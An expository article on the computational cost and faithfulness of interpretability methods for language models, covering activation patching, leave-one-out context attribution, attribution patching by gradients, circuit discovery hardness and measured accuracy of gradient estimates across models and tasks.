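# The computational cost of interpretability methods: approximation, caching and faithfulness

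## What activation patching and attribution measure

To explain how a language model arrives at its outputs, researchers often change something inside the model or delete part of its input, then run it again and record how the output changes. Activation patching changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while context attribution deletes parts of the prompt. Both methods provide causal evidence because the researcher makes the change and observes its effect. Both also need a new run of the model for every part tested, which soon becomes impractical on a large model or a live service.

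Several substitutes for activation patching need less computation. Some estimate the effect of a change from a gradient, some reuse stored computation or use a smaller model instead, and others skip intervention and train a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal state. The computation saved is easy to count, but it is harder to judge whether the results are good, which depends on what activation patching measures.

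### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to that vector, so at any depth the vector equals the original plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

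A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between token positions, so what the model computes at one token can affect a later one. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one raw score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

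A forward pass is the whole computation from text to logits. Activations are the numbers computed during it, and they vary with the prompt, while the model's parameters stay fixed. A component is any part of the model, such as an attention head, a neuron or a layer's output, whose activation a researcher can single out at one token position or at all of them.

A backward pass goes from the output towards the input. The researcher picks a single number computed from the logits, and one backward pass calculates its gradient, which is how fast that number would change if each activation in the model changed slightly. These rates hold only for very small changes, but patching often makes large ones.

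### Activation patching

The field's standard example is indirect object identification, a task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has 144 attention heads and 124 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the sensible next word is "Mary". If the second clause has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", it is "John". In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda uses the first sentence as the clean prompt and the second as the corrupted prompt.

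Patching also needs a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. Here the metric is the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the correct name over 100,000 sentences of this type. A difference of that size makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other, because softmax exponentiates the logits.

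To patch one component, the researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and notes the metric, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and stores the component's activation. A third run uses the clean prompt again, but with the stored activation in place of the component's own. Everything downstream of the component recomputes. If the clean activation is *a*, the replacement is *a + d*, and *M* is the metric as a function of that activation, then

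effect = M(a + d) − M(a).

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) defines the effect in the same direction. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and drops to 2 when one head's output comes from the corrupted run. The effect of patching that head is −1, which means the head was helping the model choose "Mary". The two prompts are identical at every position before the second clause, so *d* is zero there and so is the effect.

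The prompt pair determines what the experiment can find. Both sentences are in English, call for a name, and mention the same two people, so the parts of the model that handle those facts behave alike in the two runs, and patching them changes little. The experiment reveals only the parts that track which of the two names the second clause repeats. Wang and colleagues took their replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names, which also disturbs the parts that detect whether any name is repeated. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends narrow changes, like the one in this prompt pair, for exploring a model and wide ones for confirming a finished hypothesis.

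The logit difference provides a similar cancellation at the output, because a component that raises both names' logits equally leaves it unchanged. It also counts equal changes in a logit equally, wherever the logit started. Probability does not, and Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting point. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. However, a patch that breaks the model will push the difference towards zero, which looks the same as moving the model halfway from "Mary" to "John". A difference well below zero is better evidence that the patch carried the other name.

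Some researchers patch in the opposite direction, putting clean activations into the corrupted run to see which of them restore the clean answer. This is called denoising, and patching corrupted activations into the clean run is called noising. The two methods can give different results. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, either of two components is enough for the right answer. Noising misses both, because when one is corrupted the other still works, but denoising finds them. If the model needs the two together, only noising finds them.

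### Removing text from the prompt

The same experiment works on the input. A language model often receives a question together with documents that may help to answer it, and a user may want to know which passage the response relied on. Leave-one-out attribution deletes one passage, keeps the response fixed, and measures how much less probable the response becomes. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the score of a passage *s* as

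score(s) = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without s),

where *R* is the model's original response, *Q* the question and *C* the full set of passages. A high score means that the response depended on the passage. The subtraction runs the other way from the patching formula, so here a helpful part gets a positive number.

After each deletion, the model computes the probability of the original response rather than generating a new one. This takes one forward pass per passage, plus one for the full text. Redundancy causes the same problem as in patching. If two passages state the same fact, deleting either one may leave the response just as probable, and both then score near zero even though the fact was essential.

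### Three meanings of "faithful"

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. It distinguishes this from a plausible explanation, which only has to convince people, and argues that faithfulness comes in degrees. Later work on patching and attribution uses the word for narrower, measurable properties, and a method can do well on one of them and badly on another.

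**Estimate accuracy** is how closely a low-compute score agrees with the exact intervention it approximates. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses "faithful" in this sense when it plots gradient estimates against exact patching effects. Liu and colleagues also use it this way, counting an approximation as faithful if it and exact leave-one-out rank the same passages highest. Checking this is straightforward but takes extra compute, since it requires running the exact version on a sample and comparing the results.

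**Circuit faithfulness** is a property of a set of components rather than of a score. A circuit is the part of a model hypothesised to produce a behaviour. To test one, researchers replace the activations of everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the indirect-object task. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with average activations from the three-name sentences, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

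That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because in the same study a smaller circuit without several of the heads, including the backup heads, also came within 0.1 of the full model but was easier to expose as incomplete. Three "Name Mover" heads normally copy the correct name to the output, but when Wang and colleagues disabled all three, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because the backup heads took over. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports that faithfulness scores can also rank automatically discovered circuits in the wrong order. In one group of such misranked pairs, choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness score lowered performance on new examples by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

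**Faithfulness to the mechanism** is whether the exact intervention shows how the model works when nobody is intervening on it. This sense is closest to what Jacovi and Goldberg meant by faithfulness. It also matters for methods that approximate patching with less compute, because even a perfect estimate of a patching effect has all the faults of patching.

A component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model, so an exact ranking of components partly reflects how the experiment was set up. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proved that the noising effect contains an interaction term that the denoising effect lacks. For example, if the logit difference is 3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, corrupting one head in the clean run (noising) might lower the difference by 0.5, while restoring that head in the corrupted run (denoising)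 might raise it by 2. The interaction is the gap of 1.5, which can easily arise when the head has a backup. In GPT-2 small, the noising and denoising rankings of heads had a rank correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation fell to 0.15.

Interactions between components can be small. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, tested whether a Name Mover head's effect still holds after a change to a head that feeds it. This required combined interventions, which patching one component at a time leaves out. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size. They treat this result as exploratory because their comparison with control heads remains unresolved.

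Patching can also create states the model would never reach on its own. The replacement activation comes from a real prompt, but it may never occur alongside the other activations in the clean run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found such states across several common intervention methods. Many are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Some could activate a pathway that plays no part in normal operation, and the intervention would then produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

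Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how readily interventions succeed through pathways a model doesn't normally use. They planted hidden pathways in four models, all inactive on every ordinary test prompt. Interventions found by an optimiser used these pathways heavily. In one task, where the pathways drove neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of successes went through them. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range, but the figure was about 30% for one kind of optimised intervention in Qwen2.5-7B on a grammar task. Checking for out-of-range neurons is also poor at detecting pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual. For plain patching of whole components, the evidence so far is fairly reassuring, though it comes from small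 models.

### What a run costs

The usual unit is the arithmetic operation. A forward pass takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter and each token:

forward pass ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens.

At two operations per parameter per token, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 trillion operations to process a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their blocks, so for them the count includes only the parameters each token uses. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens inside attention. According to How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, that work dominates only when the prompt is longer than about eight times the width of the residual stream, or roughly 64,000 tokens for a width of 8,000.

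A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one for the parameter gradients and one for the activation gradients. Training needs both, but attribution needs only the activation gradients. Software that skips the parameter gradients could therefore bring the computation down to roughly that of a forward pass, but Nanda's estimates keep the factor of two.

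Memory can be the tighter limit. A forward pass can discard most activations as it goes, but a backward pass needs them again. Storing them all for a 1,000-token prompt takes about 21 gigabytes in a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, according to the formula in How To Scale Your Model. The key-value cache, which holds the attention data a model keeps to continue a text, takes about 1 gigabyte for the same prompt at 8-bit precision. Software can save memory by storing fewer activations and recomputing the others, but this requires more operations.

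Delay has to be measured separately. Patched runs do not depend on one another, so a laboratory with enough hardware can run a thousand of them in parallel in little more time than one takes. A backward pass can start only after its forward pass finishes, however much hardware is available.

How much this computation matters depends on how often it has to be run. A research team that maps a circuit runs it once, and can leave the job running overnight and reuse the result for years. A company that wants an explanation or a safety check with every response has to run it on every request, while the user waits. One additional backward pass per request would triple the operations spent on reading the prompt. According to Liu and colleagues, exact leave-one-out over a long set of documents can take orders of magnitude more computation than generating the response.

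## Why testing every component exactly is expensive

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the need for a separate run per component as still a major challenge of activation patching. Patching every component in turn takes about a hundred runs if the components are whole attention and MLP layers, and billions if they are single neurons at single token positions.

### Counting the runs

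The clean and corrupted runs happen once per prompt pair, and their stored activations serve every patch. Each patch then needs a forward pass of its own, so

cost of a sweep ≈ components × token positions × prompt pairs × one forward pass.

A researcher can patch each component at all positions together, which avoids a separate run for each position but doesn't show where in the text the component acts.

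Nanda works out the count for a transformer of typical proportions, in which each layer has one attention head for every 64 units of width and four neurons for every unit. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and a width of 1,600, so each layer has 25 heads and 6,400 neurons. For one prompt pair of 100 tokens, the sweep grows as follows.

| What the researcher patches | Runs, all positions together | Runs, each position separately |
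|---|---|---|
| Attention and MLP layer outputs | 96 | 9,600 |
| Attention heads | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Neurons | 307,200 | 30.7 million |
| Connections between heads | 2.1 million | 212 million |
| Connections between neurons | 46 billion | 4.6 trillion |

The last two rows count patches to individual connections. Patching a connection changes what one later component receives from a head, whereas patching the head changes what every later component receives from it. Connection patching shows which route an effect takes through the model, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) calls it the more surgical intervention. There are many connections to test because nearly every component feeds nearly every later one, and a head can receive input in three ways (as a query, a key or a value). *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small,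 which has only 157 sources of information (144 heads, 12 MLPs and the token embeddings). ACDC, the search algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), runs a forward pass for each connection it tests.

A longer prompt has more positions to patch, and each pass takes longer, so doubling the prompt's length makes a position-by-position sweep take about four times as much computation. Similarly, if both the number of layers and the width double, the model has eight times as many parameters and four times as many heads, so a sweep over heads takes 32 times as much computation.

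The best-known figure for a large model comes from Kramár and colleagues, who count 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, or about 2.6 million neurons per token. One forward pass takes roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, so testing every neuron position with its own pass would take about 4 × 10²³. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need about 30 years to do this for a single prompt pair, and a thousand such chips would need 11 days. Researchers usually want an average over many pairs. Kramár and colleagues had 120 pairs even for a reduced version of the indirect-object task with six names.

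Zhang and Wang estimate that scoring each head in Llama-3.1-8B separately with integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task. This figure is easy to mistake for the computation that exact patching needs. Integrated gradients approximates the effect of patching a head by averaging the gradient at several points between the clean activation and its replacement. The model has 1,024 heads (32 layers of 32), so using ten points per head means 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching each head exactly, across the whole prompt, takes only 1,024 forward passes and no backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, exact patching needs about a thirtieth of the computation, or roughly 20 GPU-hours. Zhang and Wang used exact patching as the reference for scoring the gradient methods on this model.

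Exact sweeps are still practical when the components are large and the prompts short. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), a study of instruction following, patched the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream at every layer, in models of four sizes and on 215 test cases. For a model with 32 layers, this takes 96 patched runs per case, or about 20,600 runs in total. Kramár and colleagues say their faster methods offer no benefit for work of this kind. The number of runs becomes prohibitive when a researcher wants to know which neurons matter, at which words, or through which connections.

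### Savings that leave the result unchanged

Some of this computing time can be saved without approximation. The simplest way is batching, which runs many patched copies of the prompt through the model together. A GPU processing one short prompt spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and in a batch each fetch serves every copy. Batching doesn't reduce the number of operations, so it stops helping once the GPU's arithmetic units are fully busy. A single prompt of 1,024 tokens can come close to that limit.

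Software can skip computations that a patch can't affect. Layers before the patched component produce the same activations as in the clean run, so software can reuse the stored ones. This halves the work on average across patches at every depth. Language models also process text from left to right, so a patch at one token can't affect earlier tokens. Skipping those tokens halves the remaining work, again on average. Together, the two measures leave a quarter of the operations, which reduces the Chinchilla sweep from 2.7 billion passes to the equivalent of about 670 million.

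The saving is larger when the two prompts share a long opening, because patches there have no effect and the researcher can skip them. If the prompts have *T* tokens and first differ with *D* tokens left, only *D* positions need testing, and each test recomputes about half of them. The total saving is then roughly

4 × (T / D)².

In the sentence about John and Mary, the difference comes with 5 of 14 tokens left, so the saving is about 31-fold. For two 1,024-token prompts that differ only in their last 10 tokens, the saving would be about 42,000-fold, which could make even the Chinchilla sweep feasible. Many experiments can't use this saving. For example, in two of their three tasks, Zhang and Wang replace a token at position 3, so nearly the whole prompt needs testing.

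How much computation these measures save depends on the hardware, the depth of the patches and the wording of the prompts, but none of them changes how the number of tests grows with the number of components. A model with twice as many neurons still needs twice as many tests, and about four times as many for the connections between them.

Testing components in groups changes how the number of runs grows, but it can miss components that matter. Nanda suggests patching each head at all positions first and splitting only the important heads by position. In GPT-2 XL, that means 1,200 runs for the heads and, if 20 of them look important, another 2,000 for their positions, instead of 120,000 to test every head at every position. Every score is exact, but a head that raises the metric at one word and lowers it at another can score near zero overall, and the search then discards it. Kramár and colleagues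 split groups repeatedly and also test random subsets. If only one of 2.7 billion components had any effect, splitting into three each time would find it in about 60 runs. Real models have many effects that can cancel or depend on one another, which makes the search much harder.

### Finding the smallest circuit

A sweep gives each component a score, but researchers often want a circuit, preferably the smallest set of components that still produces the behaviour. Individual scores aren't enough to identify that set, because components can have a different effect together than the sum of their separate effects. Finding the smallest circuit with certainty requires testing sets of components, and there are far too many to test. GPT-2 small has about 3 × 10²⁸ different sets of 26 attention heads, the size of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for the indirect-object task.

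*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) examines whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid testing all the sets. It proves that many versions of the problem are NP-hard for multilayer perceptrons, the kind of network that makes up the MLP part of a transformer layer. Unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case of these versions in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Many versions stay hard when the circuit sought is small, and also when an approximately smallest circuit would do.

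These results concern the worst case. A proof of NP-hardness typically turns a difficult puzzle into a network whose smallest circuit encodes the solution. It follows that no fast algorithm can find the smallest circuit in every network, but not that the hard cases are common among networks trained on text. Trained models may well be easier, since in many case studies a few components account for most of the behavior being studied, and the combined effect of several patches is often close to the sum of their separate effects. The results also don't apply to the sweep itself, which needs compute only in proportion to the number of components. They do mean that a researcher who finds a small circuit by a fast method generally has no guarantee that it is the smallest.

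Adolfi and colleagues also identify weaker goals that are always feasible. One is to find a quasi-minimal circuit, which produces the behaviour and contains at least one component whose removal would break it. A researcher can put the components in any order and remove them from the end. The full model produces the behaviour and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing one more component breaks it. Binary search finds such a point in about 15 tests for the 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small. This guarantee is much weaker than minimality, because the circuit may still include thousands of connections that do nothing.

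### What an exact score can miss

A full sweep gives exact scores, but only for the prompts used and for one component at a time.

The choice of prompts limits what patching can show, and more computation doesn't remove that limit. In GPT-2 small, patching shows that information about the repeated name moves to the end of the sentence at around layers 7 and 8. As Nanda points out, the model might identify which name is repeated and then move that result, or it might move the second clause's name and then select the earlier name that differs from it. The patching result fits both explanations. The two prompts also introduce John and Mary in the same order, so the experiment gives little evidence about components that track the order of the names. A pair in which one prompt starts with "When Mary and John" could reveal them. Averaging over more prompt pairs reduces noise but can hide specialised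 components. Kramár and colleagues observed a few that responded only to a particular name, and averaging over all names makes their effect look small.

Measuring interactions takes many runs. The interaction between two components is the effect of patching both minus the sum of their separate effects, so each pair needs a joint run. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, and the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776. Larger groups are even more numerous. Zhang and Wang note that interactions don't change the ranking of individual components but do affect measurements of a whole circuit.

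Interactions between components can make an important one look unimportant, as with the backup heads for the Name Movers in GPT-2 small. Suppose a head normally adds 2 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 1.8 when the first one stops working. Patching the first head then lowers the difference by only 0.2. That score correctly measures how much the model depends on the head, but it badly understates what the head does in an ordinary run.

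A different measure, the direct effect, avoids this problem by counting only what a component contributes straight to the output. All later components are held at their clean activations, so no backup can respond. In the example, the direct effect would be the full 2. In Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter model, Kramár and colleagues found a neuron whose direct effect was 12.2 times its total effect. The direct effect is easy to compute for every component at once, but it is zero for anything that works only through other components, including everything before the last token. The heads that detect the repeated name would all score zero, although the model can't do the task properly without that information.

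*Information Flow Routes* (2024) cites self-repair and the need for matched prompts as reasons to avoid interventions. Its method traces how information moves through the model in one forward pass. Because it changes nothing in the model, it doesn't trigger backup heads. But it also doesn't test what the model would have done if a component had been different, which is what researchers use patching to find out.

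The other reply is to design better interventions. Researchers can detect a backup head by patching it together with the heads it replaces. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory sweeps, which patch one component at a time, from confirmatory experiments, which patch many at once to check that a proposed circuit is complete. Researchers can also patch only part of an activation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes patching only the directions in which a model is thought to store a particular feature.

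This reply is persuasive, but the better experiments need more runs, so they are realistic only for a shortlist. Twenty heads form 190 pairs, which are easy to test even on a large model. However, the shortlist will leave out any head that scores near zero when patched alone because a backup head compensates for it. Doing the initial sweep with both noising and denoising doubles its compute but should catch many such heads, since denoising can find components that noising misses.

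## Attribution patching: estimating every patch from one gradient

Attribution patching (AtP), which Nanda published in 2023, estimates the effect of patching each component in a model from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric changes with each activation, by the change that the patch would make to that activation, without ever running the model with a patch in place.

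### The three passes

For a pair of prompts like the two sentences about John and Mary, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt, store those activations too, and compute the metric.
3. Run a backward pass from that metric and store its gradient with respect to every activation.

Attribution patching scores a component by subtracting its clean activation from its corrupted one, multiplying each number in the difference by the matching number in the gradient, and adding up the products. Suppose a component's activation is (1, 3) on the clean prompt and (2, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.8). The difference is (1, −2), so the score is 0.5 − 1.6 = −1.1. Patching this component should lower the metric by about 1.1.

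The formula is a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its tangent. If *a* is the clean activation and *a + d* the replacement, then

M(a + d) = M(a) + ∇M(a) · d + remainder,

where ∇M(a) is the gradient at the clean activation. Subtracting M(a) from both sides leaves the exact patching effect on the left, so

effect ≈ ∇M(a) · d.

The approximation drops the remainder, which is small if the metric is nearly linear between *a* and *a + d*. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that the remainder can be large when the metric curves.

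One backward pass is enough for all components because it computes the gradient at every layer as it moves from the output to the input. The gradient for an early head includes every route by which that head affects the output. An exact patch also captures these routes, because the model recomputes everything downstream. But the gradient gives only a linear approximation, in which each later layer responds in proportion to the change, at the rate it had on the clean prompt.

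Nanda's original post patches in the opposite direction, putting clean activations into the corrupted run. The two prompts swap roles in the formula, so the difference becomes clean minus corrupted and the gradient comes from the corrupted run. The two directions usually give scores of different sizes, because the metric's gradient can differ between the two runs. Computing both scores takes only one more backward pass than computing one.

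Because the estimate is linear, scores add up. An MLP layer's score is the sum of its neurons' scores, and a head's score over the whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each token. Researchers can therefore break a result down as finely as they like without running the model again. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove a general form of this rule for the parts of an activation in *Whose Effect Is It?*. One part can thus have a larger effect than the whole if the other parts push the metric in the opposite direction. The rule doesn't extend to heads in different layers, because an early head's score includes its effects through later heads, and adding their scores would count some effects twice.

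### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single activation *a*, and its metric is M(a) = 2 tanh(a), an S-shaped curve that levels off at −2 and 2. On the clean prompt, *a* is 0.2 and the slope of M is 1.92.

| Starting activation | Change *d* | Estimated effect | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.192 | 0.188 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.84 | 1.56 |
| 2.2 | −2 | −0.19 | −1.56 |

For the small change, the estimate is about 2% too high. For the large one, it is nearly two and a half times the true effect and implies a metric of 4.24, although this function never exceeds 2. The last row reverses the large patch. The curve is almost flat at 2.2, so the estimate is only an eighth of the true effect. A real component on a flat part of the curve could therefore look unimportant. AtP*, a later variant of the method, tries to correct this failure, among others.

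A gradient taken somewhere between the two activations would give a better estimate. Tanyel and Ayvaz use the midpoint in their analysis, and here the midpoint gives 1.22. But moving one component to its midpoint takes a separate forward and backward pass, so doing this for every component would eliminate the computational saving.

Transformers contain curves of this shape. Nanda notes that if all but one of a head's attention scores stay fixed, the softmax that turns them into attention weights becomes a sigmoid, which is a rescaled tanh. He expects good estimates when a patch moves an attention weight from 0.3 to 0.7, and poor ones when it moves a weight from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

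### Where the contrast comes in

The formula's two factors are the activation difference *d*, which compares two prompts, and the gradient of a logit difference, which compares two answers.

As with exact patching, a component scores zero if its activation is the same on both prompts, so the choice of corrupted prompt determines what the scores measure. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that deal with the landmark, while pairing it with an Italian translation identifies those that deal with the language. A third pair, ending "in the city of" and "in the country of", identifies the components that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model retrieves.

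Comparing a pair of prompts also cancels constant effects. In GPT-2 small, a fixed bias raises the logit for "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", which is a third of the total logit difference according to Nanda. The bias is the same on both prompts, so it adds nothing to any component's score.

The gradient of the logit difference is the gradient of the "Mary" logit minus the gradient of the "John" logit, so if a change would raise both logits equally, its effects cancel. A component gets a large score only if it differs between the prompts in a way that favours one answer over the other.

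This second comparison can also combine effects that a researcher would want to separate. Nanda gives the example of patching from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into one about the Colosseum, with the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit as the metric. A patch can raise this difference by bringing in information about the Eiffel Tower or by damaging information about the Colosseum. He suspects that the model recognises the two landmarks at different token positions, so both kinds of patch appear important. Separate backward passes from the two logits would help distinguish them.

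An ordinary gradient heatmap doesn't show what happens inside the model or compare the input with a specific alternative. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic version, a saliency map, as showing how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in each input feature. A common variant multiplies the gradient by the input. In effect, this estimates what would happen if the input were set to zero, which no real prompt does. Such a heatmap might highlight the second "John" in the sentence, but it wouldn't show which heads carry that information to the end of the sentence, or whether the word matters because it is a name or because it repeats one.

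Nanda also tried a variant without the corrupted prompt, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. It quickly found many of the heads known to matter for the indirect-object task. It can also pick up heads that help the model work out that a name should come next, whose effects would cancel out in a comparison of the two prompts. Because the variant needs only one prompt, it is convenient for a first look at any text, but its scores don't isolate a specific behavior.

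### How much computation it saves

Nanda's main example is GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt. Patching each of its 1,200 heads at each position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass uses about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to roughly four forward passes, a 30,000-fold reduction. The multiplications and additions that follow are negligible by comparison.

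He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because researchers have smarter ways to use exact patching. The saving falls to 800-fold against the two-stage search described earlier, which takes 3,200 runs. For whole attention and MLP layers, with all positions patched together, exact patching takes only 96 runs, so the saving is 24-fold. For single neurons at single positions, the saving is nearly 8 million-fold. Attribution patching is therefore most useful for fine-grained searches, which exact patching can't do on large models.

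It does need more memory, because it has to keep the activations from both runs.

### How accurate the estimates are

Nanda compared the estimates with exact patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for attention heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and for the outputs of whole layers except the first MLP layer. They were bad for that layer and for the residual stream.

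Nanda attributes the poor results for the residual stream largely to LayerNorm, which rescales the stream to a fixed size before it enters each layer. Rescaling cancels any change that only makes the vector longer or shorter, so that part of a patch adds nothing to the gradient estimate. This hardly matters for a single head, whose output is usually a small addition pointing in a different direction from the rest of the stream, but patching the residual stream replaces the whole vector. In the extreme case, where the corrupted vector has the same length as the clean one but is at right angles to it, the estimate includes the effect of adding the new content but not of removing the old. Nanda had expected estimates for patches near the last layer to be almost exact, since little computation follows them, but LayerNorm made those inaccurate too.

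The first MLP layer seems to have a different problem. In GPT-2 small, it acts largely as an extension of the token embeddings, the vectors that stand for individual tokens. Replacing one token's vector with another's is a jump between separate points, and the slope at one point may be little help in estimating what happens at the other.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues later measured how well estimated effects matched exact effects on the same task in eight models, using 100 prompt pairs. The table gives the correlation between the two for five of the models. A correlation of 1 would mean they were perfectly proportional.

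| Model | Attention outputs | MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.979 | 0.195 | 0.753 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.461 | 0.006 | 0.740 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.981 | 0.507 | 0.728 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.942 | 0.910 | 0.391 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.395 | 0.471 | 0.230 |

The figures for GPT-2 small fit Nanda's findings if the first MLP layer lowers the MLP correlation, but they are a poor guide to the other models. Attention estimates are much worse in GPT-2 large, while Gemma2-2B has good MLP estimates. Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, has poor estimates for all three.

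Accuracy also varies between tasks in the same model. Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects. In Pythia-410M, it was 22% on the indirect-object task, 36% on a task that calls for a larger number, and 69% on factual recall. In Llama-3.1-8B, the errors were 20%, 20% and 53%. They used the log-probability of the correct token as their metric, so these results lack the benefit of comparing two answers.

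Attribution patching can be much less accurate on one robot model than on a similar one. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They altered the instructions in five ways, such as using a synonym, swapping "left" for "right", or deleting the text, and then patched the attention outputs in the part of each model that generates actions. The correlation between the estimated and exact effects of these patches was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5.

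For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimated effect was positive, and larger than for any other kind of change to the instruction, while exact patching gave a negative effect. Leaving those cases out raised the correlation only to 0.097, so they alone don't explain the poor result. The metric may partly explain it, because the squared error of the predicted movement is curved even if the model's response is linear. But Wulff and Cangelosi used the same metric for GR00T N1.7, where the estimates worked well.

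*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports negative correlations in small transformers at convergence, when further training brings little improvement. In five two-layer models that had learned to track nested brackets, the correlations were −0.63, −0.22, −0.19, 0.11 and 0.59. Each was calculated from only ten components, too few to distinguish most of these values from zero. The results are better evidence that the estimates were useless than that they were systematically reversed.

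McCann also found a correlation of 0.05 in a version of Pythia-70M, the model size for which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues obtained 0.981 on attention outputs. McCann's experiment differs in two important ways, using the model's prediction loss as the metric and replacing a component's activation with its average over a dataset instead of its activation on a corrupted prompt. McCann attributes the low correlation to gradients becoming small and noisy once training has converged. This makes sense for the bracket models, which were almost always right. When a model is nearly certain of the correct answer, its loss barely responds to small changes, so the gradient is a poor predictor of the effect of a large change. A logit difference doesn't flatten out in this way as the model becomes more confident.

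The explanation is less convincing for Pythia-70M, whose next-word predictions on web text are far from certain. For that model, replacing a whole block with an average may be too big a change for a linear estimate. Either way, McCann's results give reason for caution about using attribution patching with a loss and an average activation, but they are much weaker evidence about using it with a logit difference and matched prompts.

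Accuracy depends on the model, the task and the metric, so researchers need to check it for each new combination. They can patch a random sample of components exactly and compare the results with the estimates. A rougher check needs no extra runs. Patching the entire residual stream at one layer, at every position, turns the clean run into the corrupted run from that layer on. The exact effect is then the difference between the metric's values on the two prompts, which the forward passes have already produced. If the estimates for that layer add up to something very different, the model is far from linear over this patch. This check is probably too pessimistic for single heads, because the method does worst on the residual stream. A good match could also come from errors that cancel.

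### A method for proposing hypotheses

An attribution score estimates the effect of a patch without running it. Nanda presents the method as a way to generate hypotheses, and suggests patching the highest-scoring components exactly. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) also propose it as a filter before activation patching. In the GPT-2 XL example, estimating all 120,000 effects and then checking the top 100 would take about as much computation as 104 forward passes.

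A filter can work well with inaccurate scores if it ranks the important components near the top. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that the estimates recovered 95% of the 20 heads that exact patching ranked highest, despite an average error of 18% on the top five components. But the estimates ranked one head 27th that exact patching ranked 7th. Nanda considers misses like this far more serious than false positives, because follow-up exact patching catches false positives but is never run on the components the filter missed.

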